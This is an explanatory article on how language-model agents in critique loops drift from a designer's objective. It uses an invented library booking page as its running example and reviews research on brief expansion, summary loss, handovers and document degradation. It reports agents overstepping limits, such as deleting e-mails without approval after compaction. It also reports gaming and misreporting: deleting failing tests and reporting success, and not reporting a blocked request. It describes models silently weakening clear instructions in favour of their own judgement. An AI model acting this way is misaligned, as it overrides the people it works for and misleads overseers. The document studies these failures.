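# How language-model agents that critique each other's designs drift from the designer's objective

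## The critique loop and what counts as drift

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies train these models to follow instructions, write code and answer questions. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a web browser or a way to run programs. Developers now often put several agents on one design task. One agent drafts a web page, program or plan, another comments on the draft, the first revises it, and the cycle repeats with little or no human input. The result often improves, but it can also move a little further each round from what the person who set the task wanted. Researchers call this movement drift, though they don't all define it the same way.

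The designer is the person who sets the task. The objective is what the designer wants the result to achieve, including any unstated wishes. The brief is the written statement of the objective that the agents receive, and the artefact is what they are making.

Take an invented case. A village library needs a page for booking its meeting room, and the librarian, who is the designer here, writes this brief:

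> Make a booking page for our meeting room. People should be able to see free times, book one and cancel a booking. Use large type. It has to load quickly on old phones.

The librarian has other wishes that aren't in the instructions. Nobody should have to create an account. Anyone who would rather call should be able to find the phone number immediately. The page should look like it belongs to a village library.

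### How the loop runs

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the order of steps, from agents, in which the model chooses the next step. A critique loop usually mixes the two, because code fixes the order of turns but the model may choose what to read, test or change within each turn.

Write $x_0$ for the first draft and $x_t$ for the artefact after $t$ revisions. In each round the critic, an agent that comments on or scores the artefact, reads it alongside the brief and produces a critique:

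$$c_t = C(x_t, b_t)$$

The generator, the agent that drafts and revises, then produces the next version:

$$x_{t+1} = R(x_t, c_t, b_t)$$

Here $b_t is the version of the brief that the agents see in round $t$. It has a subscript because the text can change between rounds. An agent may expand a short brief into a specification, or summarise a long one to save room. If the program supplies the librarian's four sentences unchanged every time, then $b_t = b_0$ throughout. The symbols $C$ and $R$ stand for the models' outputs. Models sample their outputs with some randomness, so the same page and brief can yield different critiques on different runs.

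*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) builds this loop for web pages, with one model acting in turn as generator, critic and refiner. Every draft and revision is run in a browser and scored. A critique can't be run, so the training method credits the critic partly for how its comments affect later versions. Most loops lack even that check, so a sensible-sounding comment that makes the page worse can be accepted as easily as one that improves it.

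The loop also needs a stopping rule. According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), the usual rule is a quality threshold or a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic warns that without clear limits, the critic can keep finding minor faults and the generator can keep tweaking long after quality has levelled off. An engineering-design loop in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (2026) ends only when a numerical check has found the design valid and the design agent judges that no meaningful improvement remains.

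The designer's valuation, $U(x)$, is how well artefact $x$ serves the objective in the designer's own judgement. The critic's score is $S(x)$. $U$ appears in neither formula above, so once the loop is running, the librarian's wishes can affect the page only through $b_t$ and through whatever the models learned in training about what people generally want from a booking page. $S$ affects the page much more directly, because it can shape the critique in every round and often determines when the loop stops.

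### What drift is, and what it is not

Drift is a sustained fall in $U(x_t)$ over successive rounds, or a growing number of broken requirements, while the agents continue as if they were on task.

The final condition excludes obvious failures, such as a crash or a message that the task is impossible. In a drifting loop, the critiques still refer to the brief, the revisions still address the critiques, and the score may well be rising. The definition counts broken requirements because a script can check them without asking the librarian. For example, it can test the library's three functions, read the type size, and time how long the page takes to load on an old phone. However, the script can only check requirements that somebody has written down.

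If the librarian would rate five successive versions 8, 7, 7, 6 and 5 out of ten, the decline is sustained and counts as drift. Ratings of 8, 4, 8, 8 and 9 would not count, because one revision broke the calendar and the next repaired it. The decline doesn't have to continue indefinitely, so a page whose rating falls for a few rounds and then stays at 5 has still drifted. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from a reference model that kept to the goal, both in rewriting tasks and in conversations where a model played the user, and found that the divergence levelled off.

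Single mistakes are easy to miscount as drift. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) studied an agent that sent client e-mails for a simulated Hong Kong asset manager, and used the term "drift" only for cases in which the agent had widened its own search beyond the authorised clients. Voroshilov did not count rule breaches caused by duplicate records; these records disagreed about whether a client had consented, although the agent had searched for the right group. Voroshilov also did not count cases in which the agent put up to fifty addresses in one visible field, so that every recipient could see the rest.

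A flaw in the first draft is different from drift. If $x_0$ has no way to cancel a booking and no later round adds one, the loop has failed, but the page has not drifted, because $U$ was low from the start. Agents readily produce such flaws. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave website-building agents briefs that imitated those of non-expert clients, for instance by leaving out colours and layout and keeping only the core functions. The agents could question a simulated user at any point, and a model-driven inspector judged the finished sites. Even leading models of the time tended to build from the flawed brief without resolving the gaps, a failure that Wang and colleagues call blind execution. Comparing only the last version with the brief cannot separate such flaws from drift, so the first draft has to serve as the baseline.

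Departures that the designer would welcome are the hardest to distinguish from drift. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) scored AI-written code changes at Meta against the developer's intent. It treats a failure to follow instructions as bad by definition. An unrequested change may be scope creep, or it may add a missing safety check that the developer is glad to have, and the rubric penalises only changes that are risky or clearly out of scope. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) instead judges drift against the governing objective. Under that standard, an agent fixing a login bug is refining its task if it also updates a related security library, but has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries.

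By the second test, the database work is drift even if the developer is delighted with it. A definition based on $U$ gives the opposite answer, which seems right for design work because a large unrequested change is sometimes the best thing in the result. In one loop at Anthropic, the tenth version of a museum website replaced a polished page with a 3D gallery, which the engineer running the loop considered a creative leap. The drawback of using $U$ is that distance from the brief is, by itself, only weak evidence of drift. A phone number and a login screen are both unrequested additions to the library's page, and the librarian has to judge which one is useful.

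### Why the designer's valuation is hard to observe

A program can't read $U$ after each round because some of the designer's wishes are unstated. If it could, the loop could stop or go back whenever $U$ fell, and drift would be a small engineering problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. The library's brief, for example, allows a page with or without user accounts.

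Models do fill many gaps sensibly. In tests of three models from 2024 and early 2025, Yang and colleagues found that outputs almost always met an unstated requirement in 41% of cases, but in only 23% where the requirement applied under a special condition, such as what the booking page should show when the library closes for a holiday. Newer models may guess such requirements more accurately.

*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools for generating user interfaces, treats the designer's judgement as a hidden quantity. The generator has access only to the part of it that examples, guidelines and edits make explicit, while the designer sees only samples of what the generator would produce. Lee and colleagues also point out that a polished and usable interface can still fail to match the designer's intent. This is a problem for any critic that scores general quality, because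 it can observe the polish but not the intent.

Asking the designer more questions helps, but only partly. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested agents that interview a user to draw out unstated requirements. For style requirements, agents that simply held a conversation scored below 0.01 on its measure of elicitation, agents with structured prompts scored at most 0.17, and a system built for the purpose scored 0.55. Direct questions cannot draw out some preferences at all. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between users and agents, includes preferences that users realise they have only once the agent shows them the relevant information, just as the librarian may have no view on logins until one appears in the design.

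The designer's standards can shift too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed developers revising their criteria as they worked through model outputs; one participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it". So $U$ is not fixed. If the librarian rates the first draft on Monday and the sixth version on Friday, a lower mark on Friday may reflect a worse page or a stricter librarian. Rating both versions side by side in one sitting largely removes that ambiguity, but it takes up the designer's time, which the loop is meant to save.

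### Names for drift in research

Studies therefore replace $U$ with something easier to measure, and the replacement varies with the name they give the problem.

- Problem drift, as Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) define it in *Stay Focused*, is a systematic decay in task performance over the turns of a debate between agents.
- Goal drift, in the sense of Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, is an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.
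- Constraint drift, a term from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, is the loss of a safety rule's practical force as it passes through memory, delegation, messages and tools.
- Intent drift has three meanings: withdrawn or replaced wishes that still shape the result, for Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*; a widening of scope beyond the authorised purpose, for Voroshilov; and any behaviour that violates the constraints of an agent's deployment, for Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*.

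Problem drift has the most explicit formula. Let $M_r$ be an automatic score between 0 and 1 that compares the agents' answer after round $r$ with a known correct answer. Becker and colleagues add up the change in each round, $M_r - M_{r-1}$. A negative total means that the debate has drifted, as most of their debates on writing tasks did at some point. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the last score minus the starting score. This makes the definition looser than "sustained" suggests, because one uncorrected mistake in the final round counts as much as a gradual decline of the same size. The method also needs a correct answer for comparison, and there isn't one for a booking page.

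Goal drift takes a different form when several agents share a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where a temporary subgoal, or one agent's role, displaces the overall goal. Its example is a verifier that keeps rejecting adequate answers, forcing repeated, needless revisions.

Constraint drift can occur without a flawed objective, because a sound rule may still be missing from the text an agent sees when it acts. Li and colleagues use this to distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap between the measure and the goal.

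Definitions of drift vary most among the intent-drift studies. Zhang and colleagues use the term for drift that occurs only when the person changes the request, so it cannot occur in a loop that runs on one unchanging request. Copty and colleagues count even a single step outside the agent's constraints as drift, whereas the definition above treats such a step as a mistake. The rates from these studies therefore cannot be combined into one overall rate of drift.

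### Four places where the library's page can go wrong

The loop gives drift several ways in. The table follows the invented library page through four of them.

| Place | What happens | What the librarian gets |
|---|---|---|
| The passed-on brief | A planning agent expands the brief and adds user accounts; a later summary leaves out old phones | A login screen before every booking |
| The rewriting | The generator rewrites the whole page each round and loses the cancel function in the fourth | Two functions out of three, in a style that would suit any software firm |
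| The critic's score | The critic scores screenshots for visual polish, so the generator adds photographs and animation | A high score and a page that crawls on an old phone |
| The agents' mutual influence | One critic proposes smaller type so that a whole week fits on the screen; a second critic first objects, then agrees | Small type, with both critics in favour |

An error in one row can cause an error in another. Once $b_t$ includes "user accounts", a critic that follows $b_t$ faithfully will mark down a page without a login, and a test an agent writes from the same text will pass a page with one.

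## How the brief changes as agents expand, summarise and pass it on

In the library example, the login screen begins as two words that a planning agent adds to the specification. Expanding the brief like this is one of four ordinary operations that can move the working brief $b_t$ away from the librarian's original $b_0$, even if the generator and the critic make no mistakes. An agent may also divide the brief into subtasks, summarise it when the conversation outgrows the model's context (the text it can process at once), or hand the work to another agent.

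### From one sentence to sixteen features

In March 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of how a brief expands. One of its engineers had built a system in which a planner, a generator and a critic write whole applications over several hours. An earlier version needed a detailed specification from the user, but in the new one the planner wrote the specification itself from a request of one to four sentences.

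The engineer's one-sentence test request asked for a tool for making 2D retro games and named four parts. The planner agent expanded this into 16 features over ten sprints, or blocks of work. Some of that growth came from the engineer's standing instructions to the planner.

| Where it came from | What it put into the specification |
|---|---|
| The request | A level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that move around in such games), behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a mode for playing the result |
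| The engineer's standing instructions | An ambitious scope, AI features of some kind, and access to Anthropic's packaged design guidance, from which the planner drew up a visual style |
| The planner's own choices | Sprite animation, behaviour templates, sound and music, export with shareable links, and the particular AI features: a sprite generator and a level designer |

Two Anthropic staff members later gave a talk about the system. According to AI Engineer's write-up, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), the planner also made smaller product decisions, such as including a dialog for starting a new project.

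The engineer liked the result and found that the AI features sped up the work, so none of this was clearly drift. But the engineer was both the designer and the writer of the standing instructions, who would usually be different people in a commercial product. A teacher who typed the same sentence, hoping for something simple to use in class, would also get a large specification with AI features, and might never learn that somebody else had asked for them.

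The engineer did limit the planner to product decisions and high-level technical design, because a wrong technical detail in the specification could spread into everything the generator built from it. AI Engineer reports a similar problem in Anthropic's earlier system, where the first agent could list hundreds of features and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

Removing the planner caused the opposite problem. Given only the raw request, the generator started building without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features, which Anthropic calls under-scoping. The finding is plausible, but the account gives no feature counts, and the engineer was judging by a standard of ambition that was not in the request. In Anthropic's more striking comparison, a single agent produced a game maker whose games ignored the player's input, while the full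 system, at more than twenty times the cost, produced one whose games could be played. This comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect either, because the full system also had a separate critic and a procedure for agreeing on tests.

### Agreeing what "done" means

That procedure supplied detail the planner had left out on purpose. A feature such as "level editor" is too broad to test, so before each sprint the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The critic reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The generator wrote code only after that. Anthropic calls the agreement a sprint contract. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone, and the critic checked them by operating the running application in a browser.

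A sprint contract is a kind of acceptance test, a check fixed in advance that the work must pass. It can protect the brief because the agents agree on the standard before the generator has finished work to defend. The critic could also object to excessive scope or weak tests at this stage, and the system regularly showed both agents the original specification again. Anthropic's engineer read the logs and concluded that the critic had kept the implementation in line with the specification.

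However, the planner wrote the specification from one sentence, and two other agents then negotiated the 27 criteria from it without the designer. Contracts hold the artefact to $b_t$, including unwanted additions such as the library's login screen. Unless somebody also compares $b_t$ with $b_0$, for instance by having the designer approve the expanded brief, the procedure can enforce the planner's additions as strictly as the designer's wishes.

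An expanded brief can still help the designer. With a newer model, Anthropic's engineer dropped the sprints and had the critic assess the build at the end. The request was one line asking for a fully featured music production program. The planner's specification required clips that users could drag along the timeline and control panels for the instruments, and the critic reported that both were missing. Most people who asked for such a program would expect these features, but the request alone would have given the critic much less basis for reporting them missing.

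### When designers judge the model's version

Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) collected judgements more systematically than Anthropic's engineer, who judged a few applications. For *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, they asked 26 software students and professionals in Germany to write five requirements each for a new programming environment, in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote every requirement using some information about the participant who wrote it, and the participants compared the two versions.

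Participants typically rated the model's text "better" on all four measures, including how well it represented what they meant. For 43% of the 130 requirements, they said the model had brought out something important they had not stated. They found factual or logical errors in 5%. The ten participants with more experience of such software found six of the seven errors, so the less experienced ones may have missed some.

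Alignment with intent improved a little less than readability, and nine comments mentioned lost meaning, lost focus or a change of theme. One participant said a revision had missed the core of the requirement.

This is good evidence that a model's rewording can move the brief closer to the objective. It is weaker evidence about a planner that invents features, because the model in this study revised one sentence at a time. The participants also knew that an AI had written the revisions, which may have influenced their ratings. Most importantly, they saw every revision next to their own words. In an unattended loop nobody makes that comparison, so the errors go straight into the build.

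### Dividing the work

Once a specification exists, a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, may give each part to a separate agent. This saves context because the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything the others read. But the agent that builds the library's calendar may never see the sentence about old phones. If it discovers that the calendar component is slow on such phones, the orchestrator won't know unless the agent reports it.

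*Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined delegation between agents in web search. In one case, the orchestrator asked another agent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy against robots blocked the agent, which didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Repeated or barely reworded requests were more common with delegation than with a single agent. Models added unsupported information to queries both when delegating and when working as single agents, so delegation alone doesn't explain the additions.

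### What summaries lose and what they add

Long builds eventually fill the agent's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far, the program discards the older conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic's game-maker system relied on compaction.

Some parts of a brief survive compaction much better than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used models to extract 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

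Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover the first kind of instruction by rereading its own files. A cancel button on the library's page is a reminder that people must be able to cancel. A rule against user accounts leaves no such trace, because a page without a login looks the same whether the librarian forbade accounts or nobody thought of adding them.

Agents also lose more of the brief as they summarise repeatedly. In a separate experiment, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.5 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7. Summarising more often had little effect on the agents' scores in this task, so a critic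 that watched only the score would not have noticed the missing rules. Salle and colleagues don't attribute the cheating they saw to the missing rules, because it had begun before the first summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the compaction summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.

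Across their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such constraints, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of user instructions survived. The two numbers measure different things. Salle and colleagues used summaries from real sessions and also counted instructions about what to build, which survive well. Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints, usually inserting a single one at the start of a very long conversation, and relied mainly on smaller, openly available models. For design work with strong models, I would expect losses closer to the 19% that Salle and colleagues found, but even there more than a third of the exclusions disappeared after one summary.

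Summaries also add things. Many compaction prompts ask for decisions and next steps, so the summarising model has to work out what the agent should do next. Min and Chen (2026) examined this in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, using simulated everyday applications such as messaging, and found that 67.7% of the to-do items in the summaries had no source in the applications' outputs or the previous summary. That figure overstates how many items were invented, because they did not count the user's request as a source, so an item that only restated the request could count as unsupported.

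In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the agent failed by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Fifteen of these involved a constraint that the summary had rewritten. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In another five runs, the agent followed an instruction to report a result that the task did not call for.

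The original request $b_0$ was in the agent's context the whole time. Keeping it there is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it over a more specific and more recent paraphrase.

### When a requirement becomes advice

An agent can receive a requirement but no longer treat it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with synthetic office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, a document must pass a security review before a company can send it to outsiders. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the approval is missing. The handover text describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent, which sees only that text, tries to send the document.

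Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of handover, always starting from a case in which the reviewer had identified the problem.

| What the handover did with the requirement | Requirement no longer binding in the text | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Folded it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the matter as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
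| Left it for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These rates don't measure how often agents write bad handovers in ordinary work. The experiment deliberately produced each kind, and its basic setup let the receiving agent proceed despite a caveat. The experiment does show that wording matters even when the information survives. In a related test on a fixed set of damaged handovers, restoring the full description of the requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A prompt to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6% but left the damaged text for any later agent to read.

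Constraint drift, the term Li and colleagues use when a safety rule loses its practical force, covers this failure and several related ones. In their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues distinguish five forms:

- Memory drift: a summary or stored note omits or blurs the rule. A ban on deleting files outside the login code becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Authority drift: permission widens as one agent delegates to another. An agent with permission to inspect a live system's configuration ends up editing it.
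- Information-flow drift: private material enters a channel where it doesn't belong, such as a password-like key in a message between agents.
- Accountability drift: the log records an action but no evidence that anyone authorised it.
- Utility-induced drift: an agent weakens a rule to improve its apparent result, for instance by deleting a failing test and then reporting success.

Li and colleagues use the deletion rule to illustrate an argument in a position paper, and they did not measure how often agents rewrite rules in that way. They propose that systems stop relying on agents to remember critical rules. Each rule would have its own record, with its original wording, its scope, an expiry date and a condition that software can check. Before an agent deleted a file or sent data outside, a program would compare the action with the current records and block it if it broke a rule, even one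 the agent had forgotten.

Li and colleagues tested a small part of this idea by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from an existing collection on privacy leaks. Filtering the final output reduced leaks in that output from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but left leaks in messages between agents at 68.8%. Checking the messages and shared memory as well reduced leaks in messages to 3.3%. The replay covered only information flow and record-keeping. It did not cover delegation or the deletion example, and no live agents had to adapt to a blocked action.

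In a follow-up on the same recordings, the strictest policy stopped every forbidden disclosure but removed all the information that the final output was allowed to contain. A more selective policy kept that information and still stopped most leaks.

Many wishes can't be turned into checkable conditions, as Li and colleagues accept, and they would leave those to written policy or human review. This is a large gap for design work. The library could test that the type is large and that there is no login, but no simple condition captures whether a page looks like it belongs to a village library.

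A plain list is easier to build, and more direct evidence supports it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach that list to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and agents chose the compliant option in at least 93% of test questions, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. Because the list comes only from the user's messages, another agent's additions can't enter it as if the designer had requested them.

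### Wishes the designer has withdrawn

A permanent list creates a new problem when the designer changes something. If the librarian asks for a waiting list but drops the idea after seeing a draft, the next version may still ask visitors for the contact details that a waiting list would need. Zhang and colleagues call this intent drift, and in September 2026 they published a benchmark, INTENTFLUX, to measure it.

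Zhang and colleagues started with tasks that already had a scoring method, including programming, arithmetic, database queries and summaries. A model playing the user then revealed each task over a conversation, adding, replacing and withdrawing requirements. Some requirements were temporary values, such as a programming language that the user later changed, and others were decoys, constraints that the user later withdrew. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it after its withdrawal would lower the score.

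Across 627 tasks, the mean score fell from 0.476 in conversations with few outdated wishes to 0.384 in those with many. Users changed requirements in both groups, so the drop doesn't measure the full effect of changing them. The conversations with many outdated wishes were also much longer, averaging 37 turns instead of 13.

Another comparison, on 125 tasks, separated the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a changing request. The tested model scored 0.778 when it received the final request in one message, 0.734 when the conversation was long but the request stayed the same, and 0.469 when the request changed during the conversation. Most of the loss therefore came from the changes rather than the number of turns.

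Ordinary summaries didn't reliably help. On a medium-difficulty version of the 125 tasks, the model scored 0.367 without any aid, while two systems that shorten the history scored 0.354 and 0.392. Even an accurate summary can keep both an old request and its replacement, so the generator still has to work out which one applies.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, STATEFORGE, updates a list of active requirements after every message. If the user withdraws a requirement, the system removes it and any conclusions that depended on it. In the library case, it should drop the contact form as well as the waiting list. STATEFORGE raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying a perfectly accurate final list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single clear request, so the earlier conversation still affected the result even when the list was correct.

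The gain may not depend on the list format. In a rerun with equal computing budgets, STATEFORGE scored 0.428 and a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference too small to show that either is better. The evidence supports restating what is current before the generator writes, but doesn't yet favour a structured list over a well-made recap.

People who oversee the work may also need to see requirements that no longer apply. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose team kept retired requirements visible so that a changed one "does not silently disappear". Another practitioner numbered requirements and traced each one into the specification. These practices can coexist with STATEFORGE because they serve different readers. A team could keep the full, numbered history in a file for the designer and give the generator only the entries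 that still apply. The librarian could then see that the waiting list was dropped on purpose, and that nobody ever asked for user accounts.

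## How repeated rewriting damages an artefact and pulls it towards the models' habits

Even if the librarian's four sentences reach the generator unchanged in every round and the critic's suggestions are all sensible, the booking page can still get worse, because each revision is another chance to change something that nobody wanted changed. The generator might drop Thursday evenings while reformatting the calendar. It might also add a banner photograph and a row of icons because many booking pages in its training data have them.

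The missing Thursdays are an example of damage, an accidental error that could have happened anywhere on the page. The banner is an example of pull, in which the model's habits push every version in the same direction. If the loop ran on ten different first drafts, damage would leave different faults on each page, while pull would make the pages resemble one another. Putting the Thursdays back repairs the page, but if the librarian deletes the banner, the next revision may well restore it.

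### Measuring damage by undoing each edit

An edit is supposed to change the document, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by using reversible edits. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Given a second instruction, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

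Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 from such pairs of instructions. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, program code and music notation. The documents are real ones from the web and are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. A full test consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions, with no critic involved. Each interaction is a separate session in which the model sees only the current files, so it can't look back at the original.

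A scoring program written for each kind of document then compares the original $s$ with the version $\hat{s}$ that comes back:

$$RS@k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Here $k$ is the number of interactions, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1, or 100%. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot.

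The table shows the three strongest of the 19 models, with GPT-4o from 2024 for comparison.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs that lost at least 10 points in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

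The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results varied greatly with the kind of document. Seventeen models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work at that level.

### Why the average loss per interaction misleads

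If a document kept the same fraction of its content at every interaction and ended with 75% after 20, that fraction would be

$$0.75^{1/20} \approx 0.986$$

or a loss of about 1.4% each time. This sounds like gentle wear, and a designer might reasonably conclude that two or three extra rounds would do little harm.

In individual runs, a model often gets several round trips almost perfectly right and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure, and such drops account for about 80% of the damage they measured. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure. Stronger models made fewer large mistakes, and made them later, but did not make fewer small ones.

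The constant rate also underestimates early losses and overestimates later ones. It predicts a score of about 87 after ten interactions, but the best three models averaged 82. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the same tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 58.7, whereas its rate of loss over the first 20 interactions would have left it with about 21. The loss slowed but had not stopped by the end. Perhaps a model first breaks the parts it handles badly and then has less left to break, though the experiment did not test this.

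Checking a round or two by hand reveals little about how a long loop will end. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

The errors of strong models are also harder to see. Weak models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. On the library's page, a missing cancel button is obvious to anyone who looks for it, but a button that cancels somebody else's booking looks fine in a screenshot. A model acting as critic may not catch such errors either. When Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose measures of similarity, including judgements by GPT-5.4, these captured at most 25% of the variation in the paper's own scores.

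### Size, clutter and tools

Larger documents degraded more, and the gap widened with every round. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. The library's page might fit in a few thousand tokens, but a whole application would be far larger, so the average from DELEGATE-52 may understate the damage done by a generator that regularly rewrites all of its code.

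Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. By default, each test included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which were files on the same topic that the task did not need, such as the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses in the accounts test. Removing the distractors raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. A design loop collects a lot of such material, including old drafts, settled critiques and notes on features the designer has since dropped.

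When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, final scores fell by 6 points on average, and by 3 for GPT-5.4. With tools, the models had two to five times as much text to read. They could also search and replace instead of writing out the whole document again, but they often wrote the files out in full anyway, though GPT-5.4 used code much more than GPT-4.1 did.

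I would not take this as evidence against tools in general, because Laban and colleagues describe their setup as basic and deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do. They also found that splitting, merging and classifying content caused more damage than local changes. A generator that edits only three lines of the booking page should therefore do less harm than one that writes a new page every round, although the experiment did not compare the two.

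### What later tests add

The 25% figure is not a reliable guide to models at the end of 2026, because the GPT-5.4 in the test dates from March and scores on DELEGATE-52 had been rising quickly, from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), posted in May after the paper had drawn attention, presents the work as a controlled way to evaluate long delegated tasks. That is a good reason to trust the comparisons between conditions more than the 25% figure.

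Later benchmarks found related faults but did not measure how they accumulate over 20 interactions. *DocOps* (2026), published in July, tested agents on complex office documents. The agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the document as a whole, and one finished PDF still contained outdated and misplaced parts. Other edits damaged things a reader wouldn't notice on the page, such as spreadsheet formulas, validation rules and bookmarks. In November, *WordEval* (2026) compared eight agent systems on edits to synthetic Microsoft Word documents. Even the strongest system scored lower when it had to make several edits in one document than when it made a single edit.

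*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) ran a different kind of test on 15 models, including the newest. It gave them 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, Gemini 4 Neon in 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model admitted in about three quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgement.

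These were mostly single drafts, so the rates can't show whether such changes build up over ten rounds. They do show that even a very capable model can depart from a clear instruction, and the admissions suggest that many of the departures were not accidental. A model with its own view of what a policy or contract should contain will tend to apply that view again in the next revision, so the effect is closer to a pull towards the model's habits than to damage.

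### How an attractor works

Researchers use the word attractor for a form towards which repeated rewriting tends, largely whatever the starting point. The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let $x_t$ stand for the number of features on the library's page after $t$ revisions. Suppose the generator's habits favour booking pages with 12 features, and each revision closes 30% of the gap between the present number and 12:

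$$x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t + 0.3(12)$$

A page that starts with 3 features has 5.7 after one revision, 7.6 after two and 8.9 after three. (The fractions make sense as averages over many runs.) A page that starts with 30 features goes to 24.6, 20.8 and 18.2. Both tend towards 12, because the formula turns 12 into 12. In general,

$$x_t - 12 = 0.7^t(x_0 - 12)$$

so the distance from 12 shrinks by the same proportion in every round. No single revision looks unreasonable, since even the largest adds fewer than three features to the small page. By the tenth round, though, that page has about 11.7.

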